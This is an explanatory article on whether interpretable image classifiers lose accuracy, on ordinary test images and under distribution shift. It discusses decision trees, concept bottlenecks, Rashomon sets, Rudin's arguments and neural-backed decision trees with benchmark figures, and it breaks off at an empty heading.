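# The accuracy cost of interpretability in image recognition and under distribution shift

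## What is being compared: kinds of explainability and kinds of accuracy

Image classification assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "gull" for a photograph of a bird or "tumour" for an image of a tissue sample. The most accurate image classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can follow that arithmetic by eye and explain why the network classified a given photograph as "gull". People can follow some simpler models, but many believe that choosing one means giving up accuracy.

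The usual example of the trade-off between explainability and accuracy is the decision tree, a model that sorts its input through a sequence of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a label. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, and Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, both open by saying that a tree is easier to explain than a deep network but less accurate, then argue that this rule has exceptions. More recently, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a fundamental drawback of interpretable models, that they can represent fewer functions. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious and reports the opposing view, that it is sound in theory but seldom appears in practice.

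On raw pixels, a single decision tree is much less accurate than a neural network. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024), a tree correctly classifies 30.46% of test images on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. The strongest network the paper cites gets 99.5%. The gap is smaller on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) reports 80% for a tree and 98% for a convolutional network. Trees do worse because the same pen stroke lands on different pixels in different images, so a test on one pixel reveals little. These gaps may not show how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable, because the tree and the network also differ in many other ways.

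### How an image classifier works

A modern image classifier has two parts. The backbone, a deep network, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The final classifier, usually a single linear layer, multiplies the features by each class's weights and adds up the results to get that class's score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The whole model is $f(x) = w(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the backbone and $w$ is the final classifier.

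Training needs images with known labels. For each one, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class: about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all $n$ training images:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

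This formula does not depend on how the model arrives at its answer. Zunino and colleagues give the example of a soccer ball that nearly always appears on a soccer field. A network that responds to the grass can reduce the loss about as well as one that responds to the ball.

People usually build an image classifier from a backbone already trained on a larger collection of images. They either adjust all the backbone's weights for the new task (fine-tuning) or freeze it and fit only a linear classifier on its features (a linear probe). Either way, much of the classifier's accuracy comes from images outside the new task's training set, which complicates any comparison between two models.

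### Where the explanation sits

Suppose someone cuts a gull out of a photograph and pastes it onto a picture of a bamboo forest, and a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds labels the result "landbird". At least three different properties are called explainability, and each would let a person investigating this error check something different.

One kind of explainability comes from a transparent model class, such as a decision tree or a linear model with few terms, whose whole computation a person can follow. For the gull, one could trace the path through the tree and list every test that led to "landbird". How useful that list is depends on what the tests measure. Checking whether the pixel in row 40, column 112 is darker than some value is an exact test, but it gives almost no information about birds. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability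 for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A very large tree is transparent but too big to take in, and a sparse linear model becomes hard to read when its inputs are complex features from another model. The second case is very common with images, because it includes any simple model that sits on top of a backbone.

Another approach keeps the deep network but forces its computation through a readable intermediate layer. The main example is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write as $f(g(x))$ in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Here $g$ turns the image into scores for named concepts such as wing colour or beak shape, and $f$ turns those scores into the label, so the label depends on the image only through the concepts. A birder could check the scores for the gull, correct a wrong beak shape and see whether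 the label changes. However, the model doesn't show how $g$ produced the score for "grey wing", and $g$ may have used the bamboo in the background.

Prototype networks also fit here. *OPAL* (2026) describes them as comparing regions of the image with prototypes learned in training, with readable values that measure resemblance, such as how closely a patch resembles a stored beak. In both designs, the names and examples attached to the layer need their own tests, because word labels do not make a layer readable. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports strong accuracy from a concept model whose 512 "concepts" were random words.

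The remaining property is a constraint on which image regions the network uses as evidence. Zunino and colleagues define an explanation as the regions on which the network bases its decision. They show these regions with a saliency map, a heat map that scores each pixel's contribution. During training, they use object outlines to steer the network towards evidence on the object. For the gull, the map would show whether the evidence for "landbird" was on the bird or on the bamboo. This checks only the location of the evidence, and the network's arithmetic remains as opaque as before. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) argue that a saliency map doesn't help when a model uses the right object for the wrong reasons.

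These properties restrict a model in different ways, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce accuracy by the same amount. A transparent model class limits which functions the model can compute. A concept layer limits how much information about the image reaches the label. A region constraint like Zunino's does not change the architecture and only influences which of the many possible solutions training finds.

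Post-hoc explanation differs from all of this because it uses a separate method, such as Grad-CAM, SHAP or LIME, to explain the predictions of a finished black-box model. The model does not change, so neither does its accuracy, as *Improving Explanations* points out, and there is no loss of accuracy to measure. However, Sokol and Vogt note that nothing guarantees the explanation is true to the underlying model. The explanation may also be hard to obtain. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to a finished bird classifier to recover the concepts from its features, the probes got about 9% of concept values wrong, compared with 3% for a network trained with a concept layer. A saliency map of a finished network is also post-hoc. It becomes part of a constraint only when it feeds back into training and changes the network.

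### Accuracy on which images

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on test images from the same source as the training images. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share on images from a different source, or with changed correlations. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications, treats all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or cameras, and distinguishes two kinds of shift. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training. In subpopulation shift, every test domain occurs in training, but the proportions differ.

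Under subpopulation shift, average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on small groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the images into groups by label and by a misleading attribute, measure accuracy in each group and take the lowest. On their Waterbirds dataset, a network with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model could therefore get every bird in that group wrong and lose little more than one percentage point on average. Researchers still usually report both measures, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*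 (2025).

"Distribution shift" covers several quite different events:

- A change of style, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches. The shape of an elephant survives, while its texture and colour do not.
- A broken correlation. The background predicted the label in training and stops doing so, as with the soccer ball and the grass. A feature like this is spurious; one whose relation to the label survives the shift is invariant.
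- A new hospital or camera. In the WILDS experiments of Koh and colleagues, a tumour detector fell from 93.2% at the hospitals it was trained on to 70.3% at a new one, and earlier work points to differences in how laboratories stain their slides. On new wildlife cameras a species classifier's F1 score, a measure that here gives extra weight to rare species, fell from 47.0 to 31.0.
- Image corruption, such as noise, blur or fog. ImageNet-C, a standard test, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

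Success under one kind of distribution shift may not carry over to another. The WILDS paper cites models that handle corrupted images well but fail on a new dataset, and a method that improved performance on a standard set of images but consistently reduced it on satellite photographs. Any claim that explainability improves "robustness" therefore needs to specify the kind of shift.

Accuracy may also drop from one test set to another because the new images are harder, rather than because of the shift itself. In the WILDS example, some regions grow wheat more densely, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to count for any model, including one trained in those regions. Comparing two models on the same shifted images avoids this problem.

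### The datasets

Three of the most important datasets here come from the same bird photographs. CUB-200 has 11,788 of them, and Koh and colleagues use 112 yes-or-no attributes per bird as concepts. Because the original attribute labels are noisy, they take a majority vote within each species and give every bird of that species the same values, so a crow is labelled as having black wings even when its wings are out of view.

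To build Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs, pasted them onto scenes of land or water, and reduced the 200 species to two classes. In training, 95% of each class appears on its matching background. In the test set, each class is split evenly between land and water, so the background does not help predict the class. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the sizes of the three splits. TravelingBirds is harsher because the background predicts the species perfectly in training but is misleading in the test. It keeps all 200 species, pairs each with its own kind of place in training, and reshuffles the pairs for the test.

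| Dataset | Images | Classes | What differs between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 11,788 | 200 bird species | Nothing by design |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 training, 1,199 validation, 5,794 test | 2 | How often each class appears on each background |
| TravelingBirds | CUB-200 birds on new backgrounds | 200 bird species | Which background goes with which species |
| ImageNet | About 1.3 million for training | 1,000 | Nothing by design |
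| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Style: photo, art, cartoon, sketch |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Style: clipart, infographic, painting, quick drawing, real, sketch |

On PACS and DomainNet, researchers usually train on all styles but one and test on the remaining one. ImageNet also serves as the pretraining dataset for many backbones.

### The interpretability cost and a fair comparison

The interpretability cost is a difference between two accuracies on a stated test set $T$:

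$$\text{cost}_T = \text{accuracy}_T(\text{best comparable unconstrained model}) - \text{accuracy}_T(\text{interpretable model})$$

A negative accuracy cost means that the interpretable model is more accurate. The same pair of models can have a positive cost on ordinary test images and a negative one after a distribution shift. Most of the difficulty in measuring the cost is deciding whether two models are comparable.

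The backbone, the deep network that supplies a model's features, matters most to the accuracy gap. The tree that trailed the best network by 69 points on CIFAR-10 worked from raw pixels. Wan and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to the features of a ResNet18, a fairly small deep network, and compared it with that network's own final layer. On CIFAR-10, the tree scored 93.97% and the network 94.97%, so nearly all of the 69-point gap came from the missing backbone. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was wider, 64.45% against 75.92%. This comparison is fairer, but it measures the accuracy lost for a weaker kind of transparency, because the tree's tests now concern unnamed outputs of a deep network.

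Pre-training data should match as well. The 99.5% network on CIFAR-10 had learned from other images beforehand, and the pixel tree had not.

Differences in training labels are easier to overlook. A concept model learns from attribute annotations and a region-constrained model from object outlines, and an unconstrained network could benefit from either. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a control that has no bottleneck but predicts the bird attributes as a side task. Its error on CUB-200 was 16.2%, against 17.5% for the standard network trained without attribute labels. The accuracy loss from any concept bottleneck on that dataset is 1.3 points larger when measured against this control.

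Tuning can outweigh every other factor when the measure is worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network on Waterbirds under three settings, using plain ERM and no explainability method. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with default settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. An interpretable model that scored 40% would be 20 points worse than the first of these baselines but about 33 points better than the last. The images used for tuning also matter. Sagawa and colleagues chose settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, which someone with only the skewed training data would not have. If only the interpretable model is tuned on such a set, part of any gain comes from the tuning.

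## The argument that interpretability must cost accuracy

Many people expect interpretable models to be less accurate even in a fair comparison, because of a short argument that needs no measurements:

1. Interpretable models are a subset of all the models one could use.
2. The best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set.
3. The most accurate model is usually too complicated for a person to read.

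If interpretable models are a subset of all models, requiring interpretability cannot raise the highest achievable accuracy, because any interpretable model could also be chosen without the requirement. The stronger conclusion, that the requirement usually lowers accuracy, also assumes that the most accurate models are complicated, which is an empirical question.

### Where the argument comes from

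The factual claim goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. His essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) contrasted statisticians who assume a model of how the data arose with a minority, which he put at 2%, who treat that process as unknown and judge a method by how well it predicts. Breiman sided with the minority. He also described an "Occam dilemma", in which simple, readable functions do not usually predict best. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that after 25 years of more powerful computers, the dilemma clearly does not hold in general.

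The best-known illustration of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a chart from the announcement of the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It plots learning methods by performance and explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also questions whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

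### The best possible model and the one that training finds

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out what follows if one takes the subset idea literally. They do not define interpretability. They suppose that somebody can judge each model in a set $\mathcal{H}$ as interpretable or not, and they write $\mathcal{H}_I$ for the approved ones. These could be the trees below a certain depth, or the image classifiers whose highlighted regions look sensible to human annotators, so the analysis covers region constraints as well as transparent models. The risk $R(h)$ of a model is the probability that it misclassifies a new example. Then

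$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h)$$

This is the subset argument in symbols, and it is true. But it compares the best model in each set, and nobody knows which model that is. Training has only a finite sample to go on, and it picks a model $\hat{h}$ that does well on that sample. The risk of this model has two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

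The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. Restricting the set can never reduce the approximation error, but it may well reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck.

In a hypothetical example, the best unrestricted model has a risk of 2%, but training on the available data yields one with a risk of 8%, a gap of 6 points. The best interpretable model has a risk of 4%, and training yields one with a risk of 5%, a gap of 1 point. The subset argument holds for the best models, but the trained interpretable model has a lower risk than the trained unrestricted one. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that a restriction can hurt, help or make no difference, depending on whether it changes the best model's risk or the training gap more.

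The amount of data matters a great deal here. For ordinary training on two-class problems, Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{estimation error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures flexibility as the largest number of examples that the models in the set can label in every possible way. Four times as much data halves the bound. With enough data, the estimation error almost vanishes for both sets and only the approximation error is left, so the subset argument is then roughly right about trained models too.

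The possible gain is probably smaller for images than this bound suggests. The bound allows for the worst model in the set, and a trained model can do much better. Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that when a set contains a nearly perfect model, the error from limited data can shrink in proportion to $C/m$ instead of $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $C$ again measures flexibility. If $C/m$ is 0.01, that means an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1, leaving constants aside. A restriction that excludes the nearly perfect model could bring back the slower rate, and flexibility would then have to fall a hundredfold to keep this part of the error at 0.01. The faster rate seems to apply to CIFAR-10, where some networks classify more than 99% of images correctly.

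The claim that interpretable models are a subset also needs some care, because people read formulas, and the same function can have a readable formula and an unreadable one. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow a textbook example. A rule such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)" is easy to read, but no efficient algorithm can learn rules of this form in general, unless two classes of computational problems that most experts believe to be different turn out to be the same. One can rewrite the rule as a chain of eight clauses, "(A or C or E) and (A or C or F) and ...". An algorithm can feasibly learn such chains, but they soon become too long to take in as conditions are added. The readable form loses no accuracy in principle, but it is hard to find.

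This analysis assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Under distribution shift, the argument no longer establishes which trained model is more accurate. On Waterbirds, a restriction that prevents a model from judging by the background could lower accuracy on images like those in the training set and raise it on the test set. The best unrestricted model for the test images is still at least as good as the best restricted one, but there is no way to identify it during training without using those images.

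### Rudin's reply

Rudin argues mainly against the claim that the most accurate model is usually too complicated to understand. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off, and argues this most firmly for structured data, where each column has a meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. On such data, she writes, deep networks and random forests are often no more accurate than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

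Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether someone will be rearrested within two years. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced three rules based on age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that needs more than 130 factors. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin says, it might well count as interpretable if its owner published it. But she adds that standard machine-learning methods also do about as well as interpretable ones on this task.

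Rudin also describes how interpretability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The subset argument applies only to fixed data, so it doesn't cover this kind of gain.

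Other researchers have found a small accuracy gap, while Rudin often finds none. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which random forests beat the main transparent model by an average of less than 5% in accuracy.

Rudin makes a weaker claim about images. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, and says only that a vision model can have some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She counts a model as interpretable if constraints on its form make it useful to someone or keep it consistent with what people know about the domain. A deep network with some readable parts can meet that definition even if a person can't follow the whole model from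 start to finish. Her reply is therefore compatible with the 69-point gap between the pixel tree and the best network on CIFAR-10.

### Rashomon sets

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, so it matters how large and varied that set is. Breiman's essay also begins to answer this question. He noticed that many quite different models often describe the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

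Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the effect into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of models, $\hat{L}(f)$ the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest such loss. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes within a chosen margin $\theta$ of it:

$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

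If the best model gets 5% of the training examples wrong and $\theta$ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains all models in $\mathcal{F}$ with a training error of at most 6%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in $\mathcal{F}$ that belong to this set.

A higher ratio makes it more likely that some simple model is among the accurate ones. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 models, from which they draw a random subset to represent the simple ones. If 1% of all the models are nearly as good as the best, 526 draws are enough for a 99% chance that the best simple model is guaranteed to be close to the best model overall. If only 0.1% are that good, it takes 5,156 draws.

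Semenova and colleagues also prove a result that does not rely on the unrealistic assumption that simple models are chosen at random. It requires the loss to be Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the model changes the loss by at most a proportional amount. It also requires every model in the Rashomon set to have a simple model within some small distance $\delta$. Under these conditions, if the Rashomon set has room for 50 separate balls of radius $\delta$, for example, it must contain at least 50 simple models, all about as accurate as the best model.

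For images, the covering condition is the doubtful one. There may be an enormous number of good networks, but that doesn't imply that a good small tree exists unless some small tree on pixels behaves much like one of them. Semenova and colleagues warn that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and they suggest a rougher sign. If many different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a readable model. On the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, performance varies widely between algorithms.

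Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, suggest why Rashomon ratios are so often large for tables about lending, health or crime. They show that noisier data lead to larger ratios because of how practitioners train their models. Whether a borrower will repay a loan depends on much that is not in the table, so even the best model makes many mistakes and a simple one can match its accuracy. A clear photograph of a gull, by contrast, leaves little doubt about what it shows, so this explanation gives little reason to expect simple models to do as well on photographs.

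### Simple models on tabular data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, where the columns have a meaning. Of these datasets, 79 are for binary classification and 137 are for regression. The benchmark used small models, with decision trees at most six levels deep.

In classification, explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each column, did slightly better than the other methods. Naive Bayes, which treats the columns as independent pieces of evidence, did clearly worse. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among the rest, which included logistic regression and small decision trees. The methods differed more when predicting numbers. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, a search for a short formula, did best, and plain linear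 models were near the bottom. So even among models that people can read, the more flexible ones did better on the regression tasks.

They repeated the comparison under distribution shift. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two. For regression, they kept a quarter of the target values out of training and tested on those. The ranking of the regression methods stayed largely the same, although decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking. The classifiers remained hard to distinguish by performance. The classification shift was mild, however, and has little in common with a change from photographs to sketches.

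Billa and colleagues did not include a black-box model, so their results cannot show how much accuracy an interpretable model loses by comparison. They did find that an algorithm that searches for the provably best small tree took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary tree builder, but produced smaller trees with about the same accuracy.

### Why raw pixels are the hard case

Unlike a column in a table, a pixel has no fixed meaning from one image to the next. A toy problem shows exactly how this affects simple models.

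Each image in this example shows one bar, three pixels long and either vertical or horizontal, on a grid of 9 by 9 pixels. The bar can be at any position, and the grid wraps around, so a bar that runs off one edge continues from the opposite edge. The bar's pixels have the value 1 and all others 0. The task is to tell the 81 images with vertical bars from the 81 with horizontal bars.

Every pixel belongs to exactly 3 of the 81 vertical bars and to exactly 3 of the 81 horizontal ones. A linear model gives an image $x$ the score $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, so its average score is the same for both classes:

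$$\bar{s}_{\text{vertical}} = \frac{3}{81}\sum_i w_i + b = \bar{s}_{\text{horizontal}}$$

To classify every image correctly, the model would have to score all the vertical bars above some threshold and all the horizontal bars below it. This is impossible because the two classes have the same average score. No linear rule on the pixels can therefore separate them. This failure is entirely approximation error, so more training data would not remove it.

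A linear rule can still beat guessing. Suppose it gives every third row a weight of 1 and all other rows a weight of 0. Each vertical bar then scores 1, while a horizontal bar scores 3 if it lies in a weighted row and 0 otherwise. Labeling scores above one half "vertical" gets all the vertical bars and two thirds of the horizontal bars right, for an accuracy of 83%. But ordinary training would not find this rule. Because vertical and horizontal bars have the same average score, a confident error adds more to the cross-entropy loss than confident correct answers subtract, and the loss on the 162 images is lowest when the model gives each image a one-half probability of being vertical.

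A decision tree can classify all the images correctly by checking pixels one after another until it finds one in the bar, then checking that pixel's left and right neighbours. One such tree has 80 tests, and the same construction needs 899 on a 30-by-30 grid. But an algorithm that builds a tree one test at a time is unlikely to find it, because knowing any single pixel leaves the two classes equally likely, so no first test looks better than another.

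A classifier can instead slide a filter of three vertically stacked weights, all equal to 1, over the image, add up the three pixels under it at each position, and keep the largest sum. A vertical bar gives 3 and a horizontal bar gives 1, so a threshold of 2 classifies every image correctly on any grid at least four pixels a side. Keeping the largest sum is essential, because adding the sums from all positions is a linear rule and gives 9 for both kinds of bar.

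This filter is also easier to read than the tree with 80 tests, so in this problem the accurate model is the readable one. The linear model and the tree do badly because they have to work from single pixels. Convolutional networks contain many such filters in layers, and the layering makes them hard to follow.

Real images show the same pattern, though less purely:

| Dataset | Readable model on raw pixels | Accuracy | Compared with | Accuracy | Source |
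|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Decision tree | 80% | Convolutional network | 98% | *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* |
| MNIST | Linear classifier | 88.0% | Convolutional network | 99.05% | LeCun and colleagues |
| MNIST | Soft decision tree | 94.45% | Convolutional network | 99.21% | Frosst and Hinton |
| MNIST | Soft decision tree trained on a network's outputs | 96.76% | Convolutional network | 99.21% | Frosst and Hinton |
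| CIFAR-10 | Decision tree | 30.46% | Best network cited | 99.5% | *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear classifier | 37.3% | One layer of sliding filters | 79.6% | Coates and colleagues |

The linear classifier's 88% accuracy on MNIST comes from *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). It is that high partly because MNIST digits are all scaled to the same size and centred, so a pixel's position keeps some meaning. Objects in CIFAR-10 images are not aligned this way, and a linear classifier reaches only 37.3% on them. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Ng and Lee, 2011) reports that figure alongside its own method, which slides thousands of small filters over the image and puts a linear classifier on top. The single layer of filters more than doubled the accuracy, but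 a model with thousands of filters is hardly transparent.

Soft decision trees were an early attempt to make a readable model more accurate. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let each test in the tree weigh all the pixels and send the image left or right with some probability. Trained on the digit labels, their tree was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than a convolutional network. When they trained the same kind of tree to imitate the network's output probabilities, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The set of possible trees had not changed, so about half of the original gap came from the difficulty of finding a good tree rather than from a limit on what such trees can represent. However, the tests are harder to read than those in an ordinary decision tree, because each is a weighted sum of 784 pixels.

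Most later work applies the tree or the linear layer to a deep network's features instead of raw pixels, as Wan and colleagues do.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further than Rudin and call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". Their general theory sets three requirements for a model to be interpretable to a given user. The model's concepts must mean what the user means by them, its output must depend on the input only through those concepts, and the model must combine them in a way the user can follow.

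Their theory starts by conceding much of the subset argument. Let $Z$ be the input, $C$ the concepts, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Y$ the true label, and let $I(Y;\cdot)$ stand for the amount of information that something carries about the label. Then

$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) \le I(Y; C) \le I(Y; Z)$$

Concepts computed from an image cannot carry more information about the label than the image does, and they carry less if they leave out something relevant. Combining them with a simple rule can lose more information.

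To recover the lost information, Barbiero and colleagues add a second, unrestricted model called the residual. In the simplest form, the combined model is $f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)$, where $F$ is the readable model on the concepts and $r$ is the residual. They train $F$ on its own loss and stop the residual's training signal from reaching $F$, so $r$ learns only to correct $F$'s errors. Switching off the residual therefore leaves exactly the concept model that training $F$ alone would have produced.

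This shows that a fully flexible model can contain an intact interpretable one, but it does not make the whole model's prediction interpretable. Suppose that for a photograph of a gull, the concept part gives 2 points to "landbird" and 1 to "waterbird", and the residual adds 3 to "waterbird". The model correctly answers "waterbird", but the part a person can read favours "landbird". Barbiero and colleagues say their design meets all three requirements, but a residual that uses anything beyond the concepts seems to break the rule that the output must depend on the concepts alone.

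Their main test used very small language models, with 4 to 10 million parameters, trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. With concepts alone, perplexity was more than ten times that of the ordinary model. Adding the isolated residual closed most of the gap, which falls short of the "match" they claim in their summary. When they switched the residual off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of concepts alone. The readable part by itself therefore still predicted much worse than the ordinary model, and only the combination came close. The concepts did still influence the output, and changing one had about twice the effect it had in a model with an unconstrained residual.

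In their image experiments, Barbiero and colleagues tested whether three existing vision-language models could order coloured digits by redness, and the models often got the order wrong. They did not measure the accuracy of an image classifier.

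## Trees, patches, prototypes and aligned networks on ordinary test images

Deep networks do well on images because of layers that people cannot interpret. One compromise is to keep those layers and make another part of the model interpretable. Neural-backed decision trees and sparse final layers change only the last step, which turns features into class scores. BagNets restrict how the model can combine evidence from different parts of an image. Prototype networks score how much an image resembles stored examples, and B-cos networks change nearly every layer.

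Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024, and their absolute accuracies are out of date. The ordinary network gets 77.23% in the 2020 ImageNet comparison below and 83.4% in the 2025 one. The gap between an interpretable model and an ordinary network is still informative if both had the same backbone and equally good training, but this is often doubtful.

### A tree of classes on top of the network

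On CIFAR-100, an ordinary decision tree fitted to a ResNet18's features was over 11 points less accurate than the network. Wan and colleagues closed this gap with a neural-backed decision tree, which they build from the network's existing weights.

Let $w_k$ be the final layer's weights for class $k$ and $x$ the image's features, so that the class score is their inner product. The method merges the classes with the most similar weights into a group, then merges the next most similar classes or groups, and continues until one group is left. The result is a tree with the classes as its leaves. Each inner node $i$ gets the average weights of the set $L(i)$ of classes below it:

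$$n_i = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k$$

At every node, the model takes the inner product of $x$ with each child's weights and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. A class's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path from the root, and the model predicts the most probable class.

Suppose the root gives "animal" 55% and "vehicle" 45%. Among the animals, "cat" and "dog" get 50% each, and among the vehicles, "ship" gets 90%. Multiplying along each path gives "cat" and "dog" 27.5% each and "ship" 40.5%, so the model predicts "ship". A classic tree would have chosen "animal" at the root. The softer rule can recover from an early mistake, but it weakens the explanation, because the path to "ship" does not show why "ship" beat "cat".

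The inner product with an average equals the average of the inner products, so each node compares the mean class scores of two groups. A person can read the order of these comparisons and how close each one was. The backbone stays opaque, and so does the reason a particular photograph scored high for "animal".

The names of the nodes are also partly guesswork. Wan and colleagues name each node with the narrowest term in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, that covers all the classes below it. Some groups have no such term. For example, a network might group fish with boats because both appear in water.

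Without a training loss of its own, the tree gets 61.93% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Wan and colleagues therefore add a second cross-entropy loss on the tree's path probabilities, which raises accuracy to 77.09%, compared with 75.92% for the original network. On CIFAR-10, the tree gets 94.82% and the network 94.97%. On ImageNet, with a stronger backbone called EfficientNet, the tree gets 76.60% and the network 77.23%.

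The apparent gain on CIFAR-100 comes from the extra loss, not from the tree. When Wan and colleagues trained the network with this loss and then used its ordinary final layer, it reached 76.96% accuracy, almost the same as the tree. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the new loss raised the ordinary layer's accuracy from 64.13% to 66.55%, while the tree reached 64.23%. The tree was therefore about as accurate as the original network but 2.3 points less accurate than the network trained with the new loss.

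The choice of hierarchy also affects accuracy. A tree that follows WordNet's categories, which a person would probably find more natural, gets 74.08% on CIFAR-100, 3 points less than the tree built from the network's weights. WordNet places birds nearer to cats than to planes, but birds and planes look more alike in photographs because both appear against the sky.

Wan and colleagues also took a tree trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on classes it had never seen, such as turtles, using photographs from TinyImageNet. They checked whether the relevant node sorted each photograph correctly. The tree distinguished animals from vehicles with 74.79% accuracy, compared with 66.08% for an ordinary ResNet18. For carnivores and hoofed animals, the figures were 67.78% and 51.37%.

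The larger of these gains is less convincing because the tree's node had to choose between the two groups, whereas the ordinary network could pick any of its ten classes and so could answer "truck" for a bear. This problem does not arise for animals and vehicles, because every CIFAR-10 class is one or the other. The gain there is 8.7 points, although some of it may again come from the extra loss.

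### A short list of features

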